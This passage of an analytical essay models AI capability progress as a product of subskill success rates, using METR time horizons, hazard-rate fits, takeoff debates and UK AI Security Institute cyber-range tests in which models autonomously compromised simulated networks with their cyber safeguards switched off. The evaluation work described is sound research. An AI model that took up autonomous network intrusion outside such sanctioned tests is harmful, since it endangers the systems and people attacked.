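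METR extended its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful.

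An hour of human time probably does not correspond to a fixed number of equally hard steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for these systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

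### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to METR's data in its simplest form. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is a constant h for every minute of human time, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because both halves of the task have to succeed. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would therefore complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

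The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. The exponential curve fitted the agents' results about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord hadn't made a formal statistical comparison. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

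In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the length of task an agent can handle. The hazard stays constant if the shape k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Leading models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a much larger λ, but k didn't change much.

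With a Weibull curve, doubling a task's length changes the success rate from p to p^(2^k). An agent that succeeds half the time at one length would succeed 25% of the time at twice that length if k is 1, 35% if k is 0.6 and 41% if k is 0.37.

Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind. Less than two weeks later, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have been convincing, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better. The newer horizons in the table also suggest that the rate isn't constant, because the 80% horizons are between about a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizons, rather than the third that a constant rate would give.

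The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 10 minutes if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of up to 37 seconds if the shape parameter k were 0.6. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days and k stays the same, reaching 99% reliability on 12-hour tasks would take about two more years with a constant hazard and more than three and a half years with a k of 0.6.

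We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull curve fitted better for another seven. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Hamilton also warned that longer tasks in the data tend to be more difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

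### A falling hazard that may not exist

A falling hazard would help agents finish long tasks, because an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and Zhao proves in the study of repeated runs by AI agents that such a comparison can't show how the hazard changes within a task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. An agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard one 30% of the time. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, although it is constant within every task. The longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones. (Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

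Differences between tasks can also hide a rising hazard. Under Zhao's model, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 across tasks could come from any shape of 0.6 or more within each task, so Hamilton's results don't rule out a constant hazard, or even one that rises steeply.

Running the same task twice provides more information. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if it is easy and 9% if it is hard, or 45% on average. That is exactly the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. The match isn't a coincidence. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs involve as much risk as one two-hour run of an equally difficult task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single run reaches the same total risk in less than two hours. In general:

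$$\Pr(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ both succeed}) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

Here k is the shape within each task. Zhao estimated it from METR's public records, using pairs of runs from different batches because runs that METR launched together might have failed for a shared reason. For GPT-5 in the first version of the data, the rate at which two runs of a task both succeeded was about the same as the success rate of single runs on tasks 1.2 times as long (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45). With a constant hazard, this ratio of task lengths would be 2.

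All five leading models in that version had intervals below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer version, three of the five leading models that could be compared in the same way had intervals below 2. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 2. No model's interval was entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard.

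These results rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent, at least when they come from different batches.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- The success rate across tasks follows METR's logistic curve.
- The number of runs per task, the exclusion of faulty runs and the mix of task sources don't distort the sample.
- A task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

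The assumption about the mix of tasks looks doubtful because longer tasks probably need more subskills, so an agent is more likely to lack one entirely and fail on every run. If an agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, Zhao's method would show the steepest possible rise in hazard, even if nothing changed during a run. Zhao offers a related alternative, that a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs to do it. Testing this would require running the same task repeatedly and stopping the runs at several lengths.

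### When success falls short on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how success changes with task length, using ten open models, 23,392 runs and 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. With a standard agent setup, the models completed an average of 76.3% of tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 59.8% of those that take 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% of those that take 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% of longer tasks.

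They conclude that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They assume that tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, so the success rate should be squared, and that tasks in the third are four times as long. Their two examples are Mistral Nemo, which falls short of the prediction in the second group, and Qwen3 30B, which falls short in the third. The table applies the same assumptions to five of the models in the second and third groups.

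| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes: predicted, measured | 30–120 minutes: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86%, 93% | 74%, 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 54%, 53% | 30%, 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56%, 44% | 31%, 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57%, 48% | 33%, 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29%, 12% | 8%, 12% |

Six of the ten models fell below the prediction in the second group, one of them by a fraction of a point, but only two did in the third. If we count the longest tasks as eight times as long as the shortest, every model beat the prediction on them. So some models fell short at some lengths, but this wasn't a general pattern.

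The shortfall also depends on the assumed task lengths. A task in the third group takes a person at least six times as long as one in the first. With that ratio, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be at most 19%, and its actual result of 22% would no longer fall short.

The time a task took people was a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needed. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest group to the longest, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. This probably explains much of the levelling off. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also keeps average success higher at long lengths.

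Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to positively correlated errors, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. But steps that tend to fail together make success on the whole task more likely, just as correlated subskills do. Success can fall below the prediction only if the steps of longer tasks are less reliable than those of short ones. The steps might be harder, or the agent might lose track as its record of the task grows. Persisting in a mistake could contribute on tasks where the agent would otherwise have fixed it, but only by making later steps less reliable. The study also capped the number of steps and the amount of text per run, which could have cut off some long tasks before the agent finished.

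One of their own findings supports the idea that longer tasks have harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. If long tasks were just chains of short ones, the first part would be no harder in a long task than in a short one.

When a long task is split into short, independent segments, every segment has to succeed, so by the product rule the success rate on the whole task is lower than the rate on a single segment. Khanal and colleagues suggest splitting tasks this way and expect the two rates to be close. But DeepSeek V3 completes 93% of short tasks, so it would complete three such segments in a row 80% of the time, which is what it already achieves on the longest tasks without splitting. To do better, a system would have to check each segment and retry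 the ones that failed.

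## What the product rule implies about sudden AI progress

The benefit of improving one subskill depends on how good the others already are. If subskill i improves by Δpᵢ and the rest stay the same, success on the whole task improves by:

$$\Delta P = \Delta p_i \times (\text{product of the other success rates})$$

If a model performs nine of a task's ten subskills correctly 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. If the tenth improves to 95%, success rises to about 60%. A system could therefore fail at a task almost every time and still be one improvement away from completing it more than half the time.

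But a model with all ten subskills at 71% also scores 3%, and improving any single subskill wouldn't help it much. We can't tell these two models apart from the score alone. The table compares what could happen to them next. The last two rows assume that every subskill follows the logistic curve, so doubling the scale doubles the odds of success on each one.

| | Nine subskills at 95%, one at 5% | Ten subskills at 71% |
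|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 3% | 3% |
| Success if the weakest subskill became perfect | 63% | 5% |
| Success if scale doubled | 8% | 16% |
| Increase in scale needed for 60% success | 30-fold | 8-fold |

If all subskills improve at the same speed, the model with one bad subskill progresses more slowly, because that subskill has so far to go. Its progress is sudden only if the bad subskill can improve much faster than the others did.

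Under the product rule, performance on the whole task can jump discontinuously only if at least one subskill does. Improving one subskill also never adds more percentage points to the whole task than to the subskill itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. Gradual gains in the subskills can produce fast, continuous progress on the whole task.

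### The debate over a last missing piece

People who study the future of AI have long disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modestly useful to transformative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for an abrupt takeoff in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be a missing piece. Once a company found it, its AI would pull away from the others, as humans pulled away from other animals. They also expect thresholds from feedback loops, in which AI systems build smarter AI systems. Their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on an abrupt takeoff, but they think the possibility is a reason to act soon.

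The product rule gives this argument some support, because improving the last weak subskill raises the success rate much more than improving the one before it. If two of ten subskills are at 5% and the rest are at 95%, the model completes the task 0.2% of the time. Raising one of the two to 95% brings success to 3%, which most people would still call failure. Raising the other to 95% as well brings it to 60%.

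*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that progress will be more gradual. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of highly capable AI first, and that version would already transform the world. In the example, a model whose weak subskill had reached only 50% would still complete the task 32% of the time. Christiano responds to the comparison between humans and other apes by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that later made humans so powerful, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along.

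In the example, a one-point gain in the weak subskill adds 19 times as much to overall success as a one-point gain in a strong one. Developers who know which subskill is weak therefore have good reason to work on it first, which tends to keep the subskills at similar levels. They can't do this if they can't identify the weak subskill or if nobody knows how to improve it.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely with AGI than with technologies in general, for which the base rate is very low, though it treats the question as open. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The paper measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

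Whether progress on a composite task counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on what one extrapolates. Suppose a task needs ten subskills, each of which succeeds 71% of the time this year, and the odds of success for each double every year. The whole task succeeded 0.3% of the time last year and succeeds 3% of the time now. Next year it will succeed 16% of the time, a gain that would have taken more than four years at the latest rate, even though every subskill will be exactly on trend. AI Impacts leaves the choice of extrapolation to judgment, so two people could disagree about whether a discontinuity had occurred.

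The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about the numbers that go into it. An abrupt takeoff requires a crucial subskill to stay far behind even though everyone has reasons to fix it, and then to improve quickly. Many valuable tasks must also depend on that same subskill. Experiments on small models show that quick improvement is possible, since a modest number of examples can sharply improve a model's ability to combine skills. They provide little evidence about whether a crucial subskill would stay far behind despite efforts to fix it, because the researchers deliberately withheld the practice the models needed.

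### The Zero Energy cyber range

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a recent jump in ability. The institute, a UK government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

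The true change in success rate could be smaller than from 0% to 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, and a model that succeeds 22% of the time has the same chance of failing in all 12. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

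The conditions also made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this left the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in. Unlike in earlier ranges, though, the institute had not deliberately left a weakness for the models to find.

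Counts of complete solves don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs. The AI Security Institute did publish partial progress for an earlier range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs.

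These averages allow a rough test of the product rule. If each step succeeds with probability p and a run ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed is:

$$\frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1-p}$$

Solving this for p gives a success rate per step, and p³² then predicts how often the model finishes.

| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Predicted to finish | Finished |
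|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

By this calculation, a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the share of complete runs. Both models finished less often than predicted, which could mean that the later steps were harder. But a model with a 22% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so the shortfall could also be chance. The formula is also crude, because models can retry a step and each run stopped after 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress.

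Partial progress gave some warning in this case. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, finished. Anyone who looked only at complete runs would have seen no progress before Mythos Preview.

Step counts don't show which subskill is weak. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute says the model may have lacked either the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a plan over such a long task.

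The result on Zero Energy has at least two plausible explanations. One is that the Astra models may have gained a necessary skill that earlier models lacked. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. However, earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses, so models had less need to do such research there. Gradual gains in many subskills could also have been enough, particularly since a model can retry failed steps during a long run, and retries make a capability curve steeper. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to measure the subskills of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models separately.

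Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't show further improvement, but time and cost can. Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model was almost three times as fast, although both had perfect scores.

### Forecasting a composite task from its parts

A forecaster who can test the subskills separately should multiply their success rates twice, once with the weakest subskill and once without it. In the opening example, the two results are 3% and 63% for the model with one bad subskill, but 3% and 5% for the model whose subskills are about equal. A large difference means that improving the weakest subskill could make the model much more likely to complete the task.

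If the weak subskill is hard to test alone, researchers can give the model the correct result of that step and see whether it completes the rest, much as Wang and colleagues gave models the answers to milestones in math problems. If failures aren't independent and the model tends to fail several steps on the same items, supplying one result will help less than the calculation suggests.

Forecasters should also test the weakest subskill the most. Low success rates are the hardest to measure relative to their size, and a relative error in any one subskill's rate produces the same relative error in the product. To estimate the 3% as precisely as possible from a fixed number of questions, forecasters should use about two-thirds of them to test the subskill at 5%.

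Testing the whole task many times can reveal very low success rates, as PassUntil did for short programming problems, but this is more expensive for long tasks. According to the AI Security Institute, one full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, the 299 runs needed to reliably detect a 1% success rate would cost about $25,000, and detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 as reliably would cost about $2.5 million. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much cheaper open model, 299 runs would cost about $360.

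If successes are frequent enough to measure, how fast they grow is another clue to whether one subskill lags behind the others. In the opening example, doubling the scale multiplies the success rate by almost 5 when the subskills are level and by about 2.4 when one lags. These figures assume that the subskills follow logistic curves, so I'd trust direct tests of the subskills more.

 

A forecast based on subskills fails if the forecaster leaves one out. Suppose someone tests nine subskills, finds them all at 95% and predicts 63% success on the full task, but the model succeeds only 3% of the time. The shortfall shows that something else is holding the model back, but not what it is or when it will improve.

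The missing part may be the factor c, the ability to combine the others. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but they would overestimate it for a model that can't yet combine the tasks.

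The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a similar gap in the institute's own tests. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill. But it finished the range The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Because the model already scored 100% on the narrow tasks, those tasks could no longer reflect further progress on the ranges.

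Testing subskills separately also gives little warning if a subskill itself jumps, as the quantization theory assumes. Even the trend in narrow tasks was hard to predict. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Such changes don't always require a new model. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in three runs out of ten and had never finished Cooling Tower.

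### One task and a whole economy

A jump on one task doesn't imply a jump across many. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 cybersecurity challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the same two models' jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy.

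Averaging across tasks smooths progress if the tasks become possible at different scales. Suppose a large number of tasks each need ten logistic subskills, and their midpoints are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of scale. Scale must then increase about 2,500-fold for the average success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 24-fold for a single task.

Smooth progress can still be fast. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, also assumes that different tasks need different amounts of training. Davidson's best guess is that performing all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as performing 20% of them. The model's median prediction is that the largest training run will grow by that factor in three years, as investment rises and AI speeds up its own development. At that pace,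 success on a single ten-subskill task would rise from 10% to 90% in about a year, and average success across the many tasks would take about two and a half years to rise as much.

Averaging over many tasks doesn't smooth out a sudden gain if the tasks all depend on the same weak subskill. In the opening example, fixing the weak subskill adds 57 percentage points to one task. If that subskill held back a tenth of all tasks by the same amount, fixing it would raise the average by about 6 points, and if it held back all of them, the average would rise by the full 57. Averaging also assumes that each task is valuable by itself. When tasks are steps toward a single product, as in Kremer's model, their success rates multiply, just as those of subskills do.

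The ability to combine skills is plausibly a subskill that many tasks share. In the Skill-Mix experiments, a small LLaMA-2 model trained to combine skills of one kind also got much better at combining skills of other kinds. But leading models already combine skills fairly well, so improving this ability may help them much less.
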